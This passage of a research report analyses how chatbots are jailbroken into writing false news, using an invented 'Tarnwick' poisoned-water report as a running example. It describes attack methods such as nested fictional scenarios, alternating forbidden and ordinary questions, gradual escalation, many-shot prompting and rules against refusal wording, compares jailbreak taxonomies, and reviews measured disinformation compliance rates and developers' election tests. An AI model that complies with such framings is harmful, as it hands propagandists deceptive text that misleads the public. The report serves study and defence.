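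Contradictory instructions can appear in one message or across several. For example, a user might tell the chatbot never to write false news, and also to illustrate every rule with a complete example of what the rule forbids. The chatbot can't fully obey both. If it gives the example, it writes the Tarnwick report while appearing to explain a safety rule.

In principle, the conflict should be easy to settle. Under OpenAI's order of priority, for instance, a user's instruction cannot override a hard rule, so a chatbot with a hard rule against false news should leave out the example. The attack works only if the model fails to apply that order or treats the example as something the rule allows.

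CERT Coordination Center's public security notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) reports two real attacks of a similar kind, which worked on services from several companies with almost the same wording. The first places an imagined scenario inside another and continues the conversation there, and it affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The second, which affected seven services, begins by asking the model how it should not reply to a request, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions.

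The second method combines contradictory and mixed instructions, because the model describes an answer as unacceptable while providing it, and the user mixes forbidden questions with normal ones. CERT concluded that the shared wording pointed to a systemic weakness. That is plausible, because companies use similar training methods, and a quirk of one model would probably not appear in six others. CERT rated both jailbreaks low in severity on their own and said that various vendors had changed their services to prevent them. The notice gives no success rates.

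Contradictory instructions might help a jailbreak by confusing the model, so that it can no longer identify which rule applies, or by giving it a reason to comply, as a novelist's deadline or a teacher's worksheet does. If confusion is the cause, conflicting rules should weaken refusal whichever rule is easier to follow, and similar conflicts should cause mistakes on harmless tasks. If the contradiction only supplies a reason, compliance should rise only when resolving the contradiction favours it, and an equally good reason without a contradiction should work about as well.

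The evidence leans towards the second explanation. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, rules against the usual wording of a refusal made GPT-4 comply with some harmful requests, while the reversed rules did not. The two sets were about equally complicated, so what the rules pushed the model to do mattered more than their complexity. However, the rules conflicted with the model's safety training rather than with each other. In the swear-word test, a chain with no contradiction reached 99.9%, so a chain can succeed without contradiction, though contradiction might still help.

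Other results fit both explanations. Bugnot and colleagues found that most combined alterations did not help, which seems to be evidence against confusion. But a confused model may also write something useless, which would lower the success rate even if refusals became rarer. Reasoning made Grok 4.1 Fast more resistant to multi-turn attacks, perhaps by clearing up confusion or by exposing a bad reason. CERT's second method changed several things at once, and the notice includes no comparison with a version without the contradiction.

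A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving the chatbot the same conflicting rules about the Tarnwick report in two versions, one saying that the stricter rule wins and the other that the looser rule wins. If both versions produced more false reports than the plain request, the conflict itself would be weakening refusal, and training on clearer priorities might help. If only the version favouring the looser rule did, the developer would have to teach the model to recognise a bad reason to comply, with or without a contradiction.

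## How well the four classes divide the field

Many of the attacks described so far fit more than one class. The conversation in the Transformer investigation, for instance, combined a fictional setting with gradual escalation. The four classes are a working division with no known author. Unlike an ideal classification, they leave some attacks out, overlap, and sort by more than one feature. They are still a convenient way to describe what a user did.

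### Form and cause

Each class describes a different thing that a user can change: the supposed speaker (role-play), the wording or the task (indirect reformulation), the rest of the message (mixed instructions), or the number and order of the steps (chained instructions). A user can change several of these at once, so the classes work better as four yes-or-no questions than as mutually exclusive categories. The questions have 16 possible sets of answers. The set with no "yes" describes the plain request for the Tarnwick report, four sets have one "yes", and the other 11 are combinations.

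Contradictory rules fit the scheme poorly. They count as chained instructions, but a user can put them all in one message with no sequence of steps.

All four questions are about form, and a reader can usually answer them from the text of the conversation, but the answers don't explain why the attack worked. Wei and colleagues sorted jailbreaks by cause, into competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and attacks in the same class can have different causes. Translating the Tarnwick request into a language that safety training barely covered and asking for the same report as a school exercise are both indirect reformulations. The translation exploits mismatched generalisation, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* both treat educational framings as cases of competing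 objectives. A developer might fix the translation gap with training examples in more languages, but that would do little about the school exercise.

### Other ways to divide jailbreaks

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted 78 prompts from the Jailbreak Chat website into ten patterns and three broader types. Pretending changes the setting of the conversation but keeps its aim. Attention shifting changes both the setting and the apparent task, for example to translating or completing a text. In privilege escalation, the user claims that the model is in a mode without restrictions.

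Sorokoletova and colleagues, at Sapienza University of Rome, group their 50 techniques into seven families. One family, cognitive overload, distracts the model with extra tasks, puzzles or very long input. Another, which they call "data poisoning", covers misleading examples, false premises and gradually more harmful steps within a conversation. "Context poisoning" is a clearer name because the training data stay the same.

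The table matches the four classes with their nearest equivalents. The matches are approximate, and the causes are only the likelier ones.

| Working class | Types in Liu and colleagues | Causes in Wei and colleagues | Families in Sorokoletova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Pretending, privilege escalation | Competing objectives | Impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation |
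| Indirect reformulation | Attention shifting, some pretending | Mismatched generalisation for unusual wording, competing objectives for substitute tasks | Encoding and obfuscation, some impersonation and goal conflict |
| Mixed instructions | None | Competing objectives | Cognitive overload, goal conflict |
| Chained instructions | None | Either | Context poisoning, some cognitive overload |
| Outside the four | Some pretending | Either | Persuasion, some context poisoning and goal conflict |

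Taxonomies can classify the same technique differently. Liu and colleagues classify asking a model to finish an incomplete text as attention shifting, while Sorokoletova and colleagues classify it as goal conflict. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), which sorts jailbreaks by linguistic level, places it among techniques that exploit sentence structure. In the four-part division, it would be an indirect reformulation.

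Published classes also overlap heavily. Pretending appeared in 76 of Liu and colleagues' 78 prompts, so it does little to distinguish them. Their counts of attempts imply that each prompt had two pattern labels on average. Seventy prompts gave the model a character to play and 62 told it to take responsibility for its own answers, so at least 54 did both. The two patterns had almost the same success rate, about 87% and 88%, and the data can't show which of them mattered. Telling the model to simulate being jailbroken had the highest success rate, 93.5%, but only two prompts did this.

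*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) deals with overlap by putting combined prompts under an entry for "hybrid strategies", but that label doesn't show what each prompt combines.

Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025) provide the closest published match to the four classes in *Anyone Can Jailbreak*. They sort text attacks by what the user does: fictional role-play, expert impersonation, encoding, gradual escalation over several turns, and chains of sentences whose combined meaning is harmful. They concede that expert impersonation could belong to role-play, but separate it because other researchers have studied it specifically. They have no class for mixed instructions, and filed their test of a harmful request placed between harmless ones under gradual escalation. The four-part division would call that request mixed if everything arrived in one message.

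### What the four classes leave out

Persuasion is the largest omission from the four classes. A user might ask for the Tarnwick report in plain words and add that lives depend on it, or that the chatbot wrote the same thing yesterday. The user adds a reason to comply without changing the speaker, the task or the number of steps. Sorokoletova and colleagues divide persuasion into six kinds, including appeals to emotion, urgency and threats.

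False authority is a kind of persuasion that is easy to mistake for role-play. For prompt injections, Damianakis and Psounis treat a role given to the model as scene-setting and a role claimed by the user as social engineering. A user who claims to be Tarnwick's emergency officer therefore falls outside the role-play class. This gap matters in practice because false claims of ownership worked for many of the malicious users in Talos's logs.

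In many-shot jailbreaking, a user fills the context with many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden requests, and the model tends to continue the pattern. The exchanges can all fit in one message and need no legitimate task or character, so the technique fits none of the four definitions well.

Rules about the form of the reply, such as Wei and colleagues' ban on the usual refusal wording, are harder to classify. They resemble mixed instructions because the user adds a harmless-looking instruction to a forbidden request, but the added instruction isn't a separate task.

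Machine-optimised strings of characters seem to fall within the scope because anyone can paste a published one into a chat window, even though finding one takes programming and computing power. Damianakis and Psounis treat the search as a separate matter and classify the string by its form, usually as a kind of obfuscation.

Their own taxonomy sorts attacks into six classes by which part of the text the attacker changes: the instruction, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, or the form of the reply. They compared it with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. Of those categories, 779 matched at least one of the six classes, and the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class, but the six are broad and the researchers did the matching themselves. Their taxonomy covers prompt injection and excludes pure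 jailbreaks. It also has no class for chained instructions, because the researchers label each turn of a conversation separately.

### The Sapienza challenge

Sorokoletova and colleagues tested their taxonomy on attacks by 48 master's students. Each student had a two-hour session with Minerva-7B-instruct, a small model developed at Sapienza and trained on Italian and English. They worked mostly in Italian on nine tasks. In some, they tried to get the model to produce biased, private, harmful or invented content. In others, they tried to make it break restrictions in its system prompt or reveal the prompt's contents. The students could paste known machine-optimised strings but had no time or resources to search for new ones.

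They produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers then labelled every technique they saw in each conversation. The 2026 conference version has the same results as the 2025 preprint but omits the total of 50 techniques.

| Label | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised strings | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Context poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
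| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Plain request | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Impersonation appeared in 51% of the conversations, which fits the popularity of role-play on public forums. The ranking by success rate is much less reliable, because the table counts many successes more than once. The seven families together have 311 successes, but only 185 conversations succeeded. If a student succeeded by combining a character with an emotional appeal, the table counts that success under both families.

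The counts are also small. If the conversations were independent, the 95% ranges would be about 13–23% for context poisoning, 6–15% for obfuscation and 3–13% for plain requests. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each student produced an average of about 28 conversations and may have kept to a few favourite methods.

The mix of tasks can also make a technique look stronger than it was. Students succeeded 48% of the time when trying to break an arbitrary restriction in the system prompt, which would inflate the success rate of any technique they used often on that task. Breaking such a restriction is also closer to direct prompt injection than to a jailbreak.

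Conversations that used only one technique provide cleaner evidence, but there are few of them. Gradual escalation, the nearest equivalent to chained instructions, succeeded in 12 of the 36 conversations (33%) where students used it alone. The other 162 conversations in the context-poisoning family succeeded 13.6% of the time. Students may have used gradual escalation alone on easier tasks, so the difference doesn't prove that adding techniques made it less effective.

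Prompts of the DAN type succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations. Sorokoletova and colleagues call DAN the most effective composite strategy when the arbitrary-restriction task is left out, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 16% to 53%. They also single out the pairing of two techniques, dictating how the reply should begin and combining legitimate with harmful aims, which succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations. That 30% rate is no better than the 31.1% for all conversations that dictated the reply's opening.

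Minerva is a 7-billion-parameter model, far weaker than the leading commercial ones. Obfuscation may have done badly partly because the model couldn't read the disguised requests, a problem GPT-3.5 Turbo also had. Experienced attackers also use obfuscation more than the students did. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 used ciphers. In the student challenge, only about 10% of conversations involved any encoding or obfuscation.

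### Recognising an attack and naming it

Sorokoletova and colleagues also tested whether a taxonomy helps a model to detect jailbreaks. They showed GPT-5 only the user's messages from 91 successful jailbreak conversations, excluding tasks aimed at the system prompt. It recognised 60 of them (65.9%) as jailbreak attempts. With the taxonomy in its instructions, it recognised 71 (78.0%), gaining 13 that it had missed before and losing 2 that it had recognised. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

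However, every conversation in the test was an attack, so a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 recognize jailbreaks, or it may only have made the model more likely to label any conversation as one. Counting false alarms on ordinary conversations could distinguish these two explanations.

GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. It received the whole conversation except the model's final reply. On average, it found 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For the second level of the taxonomy, which contains most of the individual techniques, the figures were 14% and 20%. Some of the errors without the taxonomy may come from matching GPT-5's own terms to the taxonomy's, but that can't explain the low scores with it.

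The paper doesn't report how often two people chose the same labels, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from GPT-5's errors. Mislabelled attacks would distort every success rate when researchers compare the classes, though a filter can still block a request it has labelled wrongly.

### Two mixed cases

A single conversation can correctly be placed in three of the four classes. For example, a user asks the chatbot to play a retired editor who trains young reporters. Over several messages, the user asks the editor what makes a front page memorable and how to cover an emergency in a small town, then asks for a sample front page about poisoned water in Tarnwick. One judge might call this role-play because a character is speaking. Another might call it chained instructions because the forbidden text comes after a series of harmless questions. A third might call it indirect reformulation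 because the user asks for a training sample instead of a false news report.

In another case, a user claims to do emergency planning for the town council. In a single message, the user asks for a staff rota, a list of supplies, a checklist for volunteers and a drill notice announcing that the water is unsafe. The request looks like mixed instructions, but "drill notice" is also a reformulation of "false news". A judge who thinks the job title persuaded the chatbot would place the attack outside all four classes. If the notice clearly says that it is part of a drill, there was no jailbreak.

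Judges could try to settle such disputes by removing one element at a time. Suppose the editor conversation produces the false front page 70% of the time, 60% without the character, and 15% when the user asks for the front page immediately. The sequence then contributes most, so "chained instructions" is the best single label.

This method fails when an attack needs two elements together. Russinovich and colleagues' swear-word attack, for example, needed both the opening question and the indirect wording of the last message. The method also fails when either element would be enough alone, because removing just one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter.

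### Labelling the parts of an attack

A more practical solution is to label pieces of a prompt and allow the whole prompt to have several labels. Damianakis and Psounis do this for prompt injections, with written rules for borderline cases. In 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks, the median template used two classes and three techniques, and 38.3% used only one class. They had a language model apply the labels, then compared its labels with the first author's on 300 examples. Agreement was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect. These results are far better than GPT-5's on the Italian conversations, but the tasks were different, and the first author had helped to write the rules.

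*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead sorts 67 building blocks by what they do in the attack: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona or false authority, 17 transformations such as encoding or translation, and 6 follow-up messages. Under this scheme, the retired editor is an addition and the request for a training sample is the core strategy, so the judges would no longer have to choose between them.

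Timm and colleagues built 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts, then tried them on requests about weapons and cyberattacks, but not disinformation. They called a combination universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subject areas. In July 2026, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert ones were universal against Grok 4.5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46.2%. None was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

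The experts relied on a small set of effective pieces, whereas the random combinations included some pieces that made no difference or lowered the success rate. This agrees with Bugnot and colleagues' results for pairs of alterations. The number of classes a prompt belongs to is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

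## How readily models write disinformation under test

Tian and Rizoiu's marketer test and the Transformer investigation show that users have obtained political disinformation from commercial models, but neither gives a success rate, as larger tests do. A university team sent eight models ordinary requests for false news in bulk, a NATO-accredited centre attacked eight models with jailbreaks, and developers have tested their own models before elections. Failure rates range from nearly 0% to nearly 99%, largely because the tests measure different things.

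### Plain requests and named audiences

*A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation* (Leite, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes AI-TRAITS, a dataset of about 1.6 million texts. The team, led from the University of Sheffield, started with 324 false narratives, mostly about subjects that fact-checkers had already covered. They used templates from earlier studies to turn these into 432 requests for a news article. They then made four versions of each request, with an instruction to write in English, Russian, Portuguese or Hindi, which gave 1,728 plain requests.

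Other versions of the requests also described the reader. The model still wrote as itself, so this was not role-play. The 150 audience personas covered every combination of six countries, five generations and five political orientations. This made 432 × 150 = 64,800 requests, and eight models answered each one three times.

Each reply got one of four labels: malformed text, refusal, article with a warning, or article without a warning. Only an article without a warning counted as a jailbreak. People labelled 424 replies. For the full dataset, written rules picked out malformed texts, such as those that broke off or were in the wrong language, and the model Gemma classified the rest. Gemma's F1 score against the human labels, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.85, with 0.92 in English and 0.78 in Portuguese. Gemma was one of the eight models under test, so it also classified its own replies.

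The table shows the share of well-formed replies that were articles without a warning.

| Model | Plain request | Audience named | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 98.0% | 98.8% | +0.8 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 89.6% | 93.7% | +4.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | 87.6% | 96.0% | +8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.6% | 93.8% | +7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 87.7% | +3.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 74.7% | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.5% | 63.6% | +10.1 |
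| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4% | 53.3% | +0.9 |

Overall, naming an audience raised the rate from 78.2% to 82.2%. According to the abstract, the rate rose for all the models, but Llama's fell slightly. The changes for Grok, Claude and Llama are small enough that errors by the judge could explain them, so Llama may have been unaffected.

Gemma refused or added a warning in 46.5% of its well-formed replies to plain requests and in 36.4% when the request named an audience, a drop of about a fifth. This is the "up to 10 percentage points" in the abstract. The effect on Mistral was arguably larger, because its share fell by about two thirds, from 12.5% to 4.0%.

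Leaving out malformed texts makes the weaker models look more capable than they were. About 30% of Vicuna's replies to requests that specified an audience were malformed, so only about 66% of all its replies were usable articles without a warning. Grok produced such an article in 93.2% of cases and refused in 0.1%.

It isn't clear why naming an audience helped. The added text also told the model to be as specific as possible and to use regional and cultural references, which may have made the request look more like ordinary copywriting. The models may also have refused just as often but added fewer warnings. Leite and colleagues report all four labels only for requests that named an audience, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. They cite an earlier English-only study with seven audiences, which found an increase of just 1.7%.

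### Languages, subjects and persuasion

Naming an audience in the request raised the rate by 7.8 percentage points in English, 3.9 in Russian, 3.3 in Portuguese and 0.1 in Hindi. With a plain request, English had the lowest rate of the four languages, at 75.6%. When the request named an audience, all four rates were between 80.4% and 84.0%.

These figures concern only the language of the article, because the template stayed in English and just asked for output in another language. The study did not test whether a request written in Hindi gets past safety training more easily, a question the translation studies examined for other languages.

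Leite and colleagues also report that Russian drew the most refusals from every model except Mistral, and that Portuguese and Hindi generally drew the fewest. These figures appear to be each language's share of a model's total refusals. The study covered two countries each for Russian and English but only one each for Portuguese and Hindi, so Russian and English had twice as many texts that could be refused. Russian and English can be compared fairly, but the apparent weakness of safeguards in Portuguese and Hindi may partly reflect the smaller number of texts.

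Models refused stories about religion, health and crime most often, and stories about justice and the economy least often. The study also lists names that seemed to trigger refusals, including Zelensky, Adolf Hitler and Nazism. But all three have the same refusal rate, 54.80%, which suggests they came from the same narrative. If so, the list can't show that any one of them caused a refusal.

The texts for a named audience used more rhetorical techniques, 4.28 on average compared with 3.01. The higher average covers only texts that another automated judge had classed as personalised, and the human labellers often disagreed about which texts were personalised. Nobody tested the articles on readers. The three commercial models wrote about 600,000 texts for $2,919, or roughly half a cent each.

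### Is a plain request a jailbreak?

Most of what AI-TRAITS counts as jailbreaks would not meet the definition used here, because the user did nothing to get around a refusal. Suppose 100 people ask for the Tarnwick report plainly and another 100 ask for a version aimed at retired conservatives. At the study's average rates, the plain request would produce 78 articles without a warning and the targeted request 82. Only the difference, about four articles, is evidence of jailbreaking. The true number could be a little higher if naming an audience also made the models refuse some requests they would otherwise have fulfilled. The other 78 result from gaps in the safety training, which may be a more serious problem for the developer because the user needs no technique to exploit them.

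Some of the requests may not have looked forbidden. Two of the templates called the story fake and told the model to fabricate it. Another gave the model a sentence and asked for a news story based on it, without saying that the sentence was false. A model that complied may not have detected the falsehood. Because the results pool the templates, they don't show how often models wrote news they had identified as false.

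The label is too strict in excluding complete false articles that come with a warning, since a user could delete the warning. The researchers also set a minimum reply length of 256 tokens, which is more than a short refusal needs. This may have caused some models to continue past a refusal and write the article.

AI-TRAITS is therefore better evidence of how rarely models refused to write false news than of how well jailbreaks work. The models were the newest available in December 2024, and all three commercial ones have since had several successors.

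### NATO StratCom's adversarial tests

In April 2026 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga published adversarial tests of language models in *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026). The centre has NATO accreditation but does not speak for NATO. The automated tests used plain requests, encoded requests, requests in several languages and more elaborate jailbreaks. A model's score is the percentage of prompts it answered in breach of policy.

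| Model | Misinformation | Harmful content | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.75% | 0% | 0.91% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% | 14.77% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% | 7.73% |
| Mistral Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% | 10.91% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% | 0.5% | 13.63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% | 20.91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% | 4.56% |
| Huihui AI (abliterated) | 80% | 74.5% | 10% |

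The first two columns show that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always withheld harmful content (criminal planning, illegal weapons, hate speech, drugs and self-harm) but wrote misinformation for 71.25% of the prompts. Qwen3 shows the same pattern. A good score on a general safety test is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will write false news. One likely reason is that a false news story need not contain anything that looks dangerous. Developers may also have trained their models more heavily to refuse requests about weapons and self-harm, or have looser rules on misinformation. *Beyond Spam Bots* doesn't say whose policy a reply had to breach, so some of the replies may have been within the developer's own rules.

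Results from the abliterated model, whose refusals had been edited out, support this reading. It scored 74.5% on harmful content, compared with 30.5% for DeepSeek-R1. On misinformation, however, it led DeepSeek-R1 by less than six points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by less than nine. A propagandist would have gained little by removing a model's refusals if it seldom refused to write misinformation. The remaining 20% of prompts may have failed because the model misread an encoded request or wrote something useless, in which case 80% is close to the highest possible score on this test.

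Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia conclude that Western models resisted better than others. Claude and GPT-5 did, but Google's Gemini scored worse on misinformation than the Chinese model Qwen3. Rankings also varied by category, with DeepSeek-R1 producing toxic language less often than GPT-5.

Most of the five models with a published breakdown wrote misinformation most often when prompted about war and politics. GPT-5 wrote misinformation for 22% of the prompts on war and conflict and 14% of those on science and technology. For the abliterated model, the figures were 95% and 75%.

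The kind of attack mattered more. Plain requests succeeded 12% of the time, encoded ones 31%, gradually escalating conversations 42% and elaborate single-message jailbreaks 48%. These rates are not broken down by model or category, and the number of prompts of each kind is not given. A model's overall score depends on the mix of attacks, so 5.75% is an average over weak and strong ones, and a user who tried only the strong ones might succeed more often.

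The sample size is also missing. All eight misinformation scores are multiples of 0.25%, which would be consistent with 400 prompts per model. If so, Claude's 5.75% would be 23 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 8.5%. Chance would not explain the large differences in the table, but it could explain the three-point difference between Gemini and DeepSeek.

The size of the difference between these scores and those from AI-TRAITS means little, because the two tests used different requests and different definitions of success. Claude's score fell from 52% to 5.75%, GPT's from 84% to 17% and Grok's from 98% to 34%, even though the later test included deliberate attacks. These drops may reflect real progress between model generations.

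### The vendor and the seven-day campaign

*Beyond Spam Bots* lists Enkrypt AI, which sells security for AI systems, as a contributor but does not specify which parts of the work it did. The company has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. That is a reason to want to see the prompts and judging rules, which the report does not include, but it is not evidence that the results are wrong, particularly as some of the scores are low.

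The report also describes a seven-day campaign in which a team of AI agents spread false claims about heart medication, and gives figures for how many people the campaign reached and influenced. It calls this account a "walkthrough" illustrating how such a system works. But it also says that the campaign changed people's behaviour and that the platforms' detection systems failed to stop it, which sounds like a live experiment.

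Enkrypt AI's *The Imperative for a Coordinated Defense* doesn't make clear whether the campaign was live or simulated. It says that "real users" repeated the campaign's talking points, but also that the project modelled operations from end to end and turned a theoretical risk into a framework. A live campaign would have given false medical information to people on a health anxiety forum, and neither account mentions an ethics review or any effort to correct the claims afterwards. A simulation, or an illustration with invented numbers, therefore seems more likely, but neither source confirms this. The reach figures can't be used as evidence of what such a campaign achieves. The model scores come from a separate part of the work and don't depend on them.

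### Developers' own election tests

Developers can test models before release and with their real system prompts, which outsiders often cannot do. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. The appropriate response was to decline the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or about one mistake in 600 requests.

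In the simulated influence operations mentioned earlier, where a user worked step by step towards a covert, coordinated effort to sway the public, Opus 4.7 scored 94% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 90%. Both models did worse in these conversations than on single messages, where their scores were near-perfect, as in Cisco's tests of Claude.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives newer figures from its multi-turn election test. The model responded appropriately in 90% of cases (±5 points) without a system prompt and in 88% (±6 points) on Anthropic's chat service. The other four recent Claude models scored between 87% and 93%. The margins of error all overlap, so the results don't show that any of these models is better than the rest. They can't show progress since April either, because Anthropic introduced a new set of test conversations with Opus 5 in July.

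The chat service's system prompt didn't clearly help with elections, but in the same card's multi-turn test on suicide and self-harm, it raised the share of appropriate responses from 60% to 94%. Instructions to a model seem to work better when they can name specific things to avoid, as Anthropic's instructions on self-harm do, although the card doesn't test this explanation.

An inappropriate response in these tests is not necessarily a finished piece of disinformation. Anthropic distinguishes failed responses from borderline ones, so the 10% shortfall is not an attack success rate and can't be compared with StratCom's 5.75%. Anthropic chooses the conversations, sets the grading and defines "appropriate". The simulated users may be less patient than the user in the Transformer investigation, who spent several days on a single conversation.

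A harder test measures whether a model can plan and run a whole influence campaign by itself. In April, Anthropic reported that its latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards in place. Without the safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. By September, the version of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk from manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models.

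Anthropic replaced this model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so even the September figures are for the previous version.

Other developers are harder to assess. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, prohibits election interference and deception about where AI-generated content comes from. It says that OpenAI monitors for abuse and restricts or closes accounts, and that a new safeguard turns requested images of election interference into cartoons so that people don't mistake them for photographs. The document gives no refusal or success rates, so readers can compare the two companies' policies but not how well their models follow them.

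*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a Brennan Center study, run between February and August 2026, in which popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. This is encouraging for voters who ask a chatbot whether an election was rigged, but a chatbot that corrects a false claim in conversation may still write an article promoting it on request. Most of the chatbots failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, sometimes including their own.

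### Why a low rate still matters

A propagandist can ignore the failures and keep the one article that works. If the tries are independent, the formula given earlier for repeated plain requests applies here too. At Claude 4 Sonnet's 5.75%, 20 tries give

1 − 0.9425²⁰ ≈ 0.69,

or about 69%. Twelve tries are enough for slightly better than even odds. At GPT-5's 17%, four tries are enough, and 20 would succeed about 98% of the time.

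Independence is a crude assumption, because the 5.75% is an average over many prompts whose success rates may differ. If 5.75% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, repeating a request would not help, and the chance of success after 20 tries would still be 5.75%. If half of all requests never succeeded and the other half succeeded 11.5% of the time, the average would be the same, but the chance for a randomly chosen request would be about 46% after 20 tries. If the repeats of each request are independent, differences between requests always lower the figure, so 69% is the most that simple repetition could achieve at this average rate.

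Russinovich and colleagues' automated Crescendo attack gives a rough check of the formula. Its runs against GPT-4 succeeded 56.2% of the time, so ten independent runs at that rate should succeed at least once for 99.97% of requests. The measured figure was 98%. The formula slightly overestimated the success rate, as expected if some requests are harder than others, but repetition still increased it greatly.

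A real user can change the prompt between tries, and someone who learns from each refusal or starts with the most effective kinds of attack can do better than the formula predicts. But tries within a single conversation affect each other, because an earlier refusal stays in the context and may make the next one more likely. A user can avoid this by starting a new conversation, although a long run of refused requests may also lead the operator to close the account.

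Low rates make disinformation slower to produce. At 5.75%, a user would need about 17 tries per article on average, compared with just over one for a model like Grok-2. This matters to someone who wants thousands of different articles, and gives them a reason to switch to a more compliant model. It matters much less to someone who needs a single convincing report about the water in Tarnwick.

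## Why the text stays usable after the conversation ends

Suppose the chatbot writes the Tarnwick report and the user saves a copy. The next day, the developer blocks the jailbreak that produced it. The user still has the report and can publish it at any time. The argument that such text outlasts the weakness behind it has five premises:

1. The output is ordinary text, which anyone can copy.
2. Nobody needs the model in order to publish or read the copy.
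3. Repairing the model changes its future answers but not the copies people already have.
4. People or other software can reword the text, translate it and post it from many accounts.
5. The text doesn't have to be accurate to deceive readers.

It is easy to accept that a saved article survives a repair to the model. Only evidence can settle whether rewording works in practice and whether inaccuracy really doesn't hinder a propagandist. Even if all five premises hold, they don't show that anyone will read the article or believe it.

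### Copies the developer cannot reach

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The operator used Claude to write some articles from scratch and to rewrite real journalism with a political slant. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the operator from using it to produce more text. Anthropic could not delete articles from websites it didn't run, so it shared details of the sites and accounts with other companies.

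Some deception requires continued access to the model. In another of Anthropic's cases, an operation aligned with an Iranian opposition group cloned an activist's Telegram account. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, and the operators used Claude to hold live conversations with his contacts. A ban interrupts this kind of deception because every new message needs a new reply. The argument that text stays usable therefore applies much more to finished articles, posts and plans than to live chat.

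### Instructions have to work

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for computer code or technical instructions needs the answer to be right. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (*The Jailbreak Tax*, 2025) measured how much jailbreaks reduce the accuracy of a model's answers. Checking real weapon instructions would have required experts, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway.

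They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (B − J) / B

Here B is the model's accuracy before it was trained to refuse, and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school problems. One attack, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, had a tax of 91% on these problems, so only about 8% of the answers it obtained were correct.

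Other attacks, such as many-shot jailbreaking, barely reduced accuracy. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost, and a model with 405 billion parameters lost about as much as the smaller ones.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested the existing safety training of Claude 3.5 Haiku by rewording sums to mention bombs or drugs. Two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. A wrong answer can look convincing. In one example, a jailbroken model explained its working in detail but arrived at 7 kilograms, when the correct answer was 20.

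A user without expertise may not notice a wrong step in a technical procedure, but can tell whether the Tarnwick report sounds like news. A wrong street name would make residents suspicious, but the user can correct it by hand. The premise about accuracy therefore applies to the report's central claim, not to every detail.

The study covered mathematics and biology questions, so it doesn't show whether jailbreaks make prose worse. An attack that distorts the request might produce a report about the wrong town, or one too melodramatic to pass as news.

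### Does inaccuracy make a text less persuasive?

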